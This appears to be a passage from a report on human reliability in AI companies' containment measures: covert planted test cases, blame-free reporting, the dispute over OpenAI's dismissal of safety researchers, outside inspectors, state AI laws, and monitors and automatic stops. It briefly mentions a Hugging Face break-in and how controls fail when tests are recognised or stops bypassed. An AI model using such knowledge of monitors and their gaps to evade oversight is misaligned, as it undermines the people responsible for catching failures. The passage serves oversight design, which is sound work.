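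GAO also reported on a different set of tests, in which local TSA staff sent people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known about the local tests, and several airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. An AI company should likewise keep its planted cases secret from the reviewers' managers, who have a reason to want good results.

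Another danger is harder to avoid. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that no image was planted, the screener may assume the bag is safe. A reviewer who learns that a strange flag "isn't one of the tests" could likewise relax when the flag may point to a real problem. The company should give feedback only after the reviewer has dealt with the flag.

### Sanctions and reporting

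Many failures go unnoticed unless someone reports them, and people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. Aviation has dealt with this by promising not to punish certain mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so people don't have to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty.

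That protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, so it wouldn't cover an engineer who knowingly skips a sandbox check. An AI company that wanted to hear about such shortcuts would have to promise more than aviation does, perhaps by waiving punishment for anyone who reports a skipped check before it causes harm. It could still punish people who forge a verification or hide an incident. We also can't tell from the number of reports how many accidents aviation's reporting system has prevented.

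There is better evidence that people will keep reporting if reporting is easy. In the 2021 phishing trial, staff could report suspicious emails by pressing a button, and they did so at a steady rate for 15 months. About 6% of those who fell for a fake email then reported it immediately, without seeing any training page. When the company told staff that they had correctly reported a dangerous email, those staff went on to report more, although they may have been keener to report from the start.

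Punishing people for failing a test makes less sense. In their Black Hat slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, members of the San Diego team urge companies to stop doing it, because whoever designs the fake email largely controls the failure rate. More than half of the hospital's staff clicked a link in at least one fake email over eight months. Punishing all of them would mostly teach people not to admit mistakes.

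A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate punishment from its effect on reporting. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

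The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was the way he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to their letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

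The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. Companies need to protect confidential information, and working on safety doesn't entitle someone to share all of it. But other employees now have to guess which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired, and cautious people will probably talk to evaluators less. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

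Aviation reduces the guesswork by fixing in advance who receives a report and where the protection ends. An AI company could do the same by listing what staff may tell each evaluator and naming someone outside the chain of command who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases. OpenAI could also test the researchers' fear by comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October.

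### Inspectors and legal duties

An outside inspector can notice problems that managers have stopped noticing or would rather not record. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

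METR is better placed to study human reliability than someone investigating after an accident. It could see how long flags wait, who dismisses them and what happens when someone asks to stop a run. But its access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, whereas banks are legally required to admit their examiners. Six people also can't watch much of a large company's work, and after a year of sharing offices they may start to see its habits as normal. Rotating the staff would reduce that risk, but the team would lose some knowledge.

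State laws impose duties that a company can't withdraw from. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, the main requirements for large developers are:

- **California**, in force since January 2026: published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers.
- **New York**, from January 2027: published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
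- **Illinois**, from January 2027: similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these duties makes an engineer read the next approval prompt. A reporting deadline also does little until a company knows that something has happened, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The Illinois audits may be the most useful requirement for containment if auditors test whether staff follow the procedures, not just whether the procedures exist. California's whistleblower protection may also encourage reports that a company doesn't want to receive.

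### What the companies have announced and what they have shown

OpenAI and Anthropic announced many of these designs in August 2026. Anthropic was already running its classifier in evaluations and higher-risk training environments, and OpenAI's mandatory monitoring was in force. Anthropic was still building its controls against accidentally weakened protections, and OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown as an "end goal". Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

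There is little published evidence that these measures work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have given earlier warning of the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because its investigators had already used what they learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting that kind of behaviour. Testing it on a new kind of misbehaviour would be fairer. Neither announcement reports how often the new systems stop harmless runs or how quickly people respond to the alerts.

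Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes accepted delays. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while Anthropic suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Leaders made these decisions after embarrassing public incidents, so they are little evidence of whether an on-call engineer would stop a run at 3 a.m. because of one ambiguous flag.

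### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and reminders | Lack of knowledge, fading attention | Large trials: from a small benefit to slight harm | Staff time | People ignore the lesson or feel falsely protected |
| Built-in barriers | Forgotten or skipped steps | Strong effect in a prescribing trial, with some harm | Upkeep and blocked legitimate work | Exceptions and forged records |
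| Plan review and automated screening | Too many prompts | AI reviewer far ahead of paid testers; little evidence on plans | Building and testing the reviewer | Shared blind spots, and people out of practice |
| Automatic stops | Reluctance to interrupt work | Sound reasoning, but few published results from AI companies | Harmless runs stopped | Staff bypass the stop or restart too easily |
| Independent second checks | One reviewer's mistakes or conflicts of interest | Modest benefit in a nursing simulation | Up to twice the review time | Both reviewers miss the same things |
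| Planted test cases | Unknown catch rates, rare dangers | Scores predict results in covert airport tests; effect on real detection unclear | Making realistic cases | Staff recognize the tests, or someone turns them off |
| Blame-free reporting | Hidden mistakes and shortcuts | Long use in aviation; steady reporting in a phishing trial | Some violations go unpunished | Staff don't trust the promise |
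| Outside inspectors and legal duties | Managers' blind spots and concealment | Outside tests exposed inflated airport results; AI arrangements are new | Access to confidential work | Narrow access, or audits of paperwork alone |
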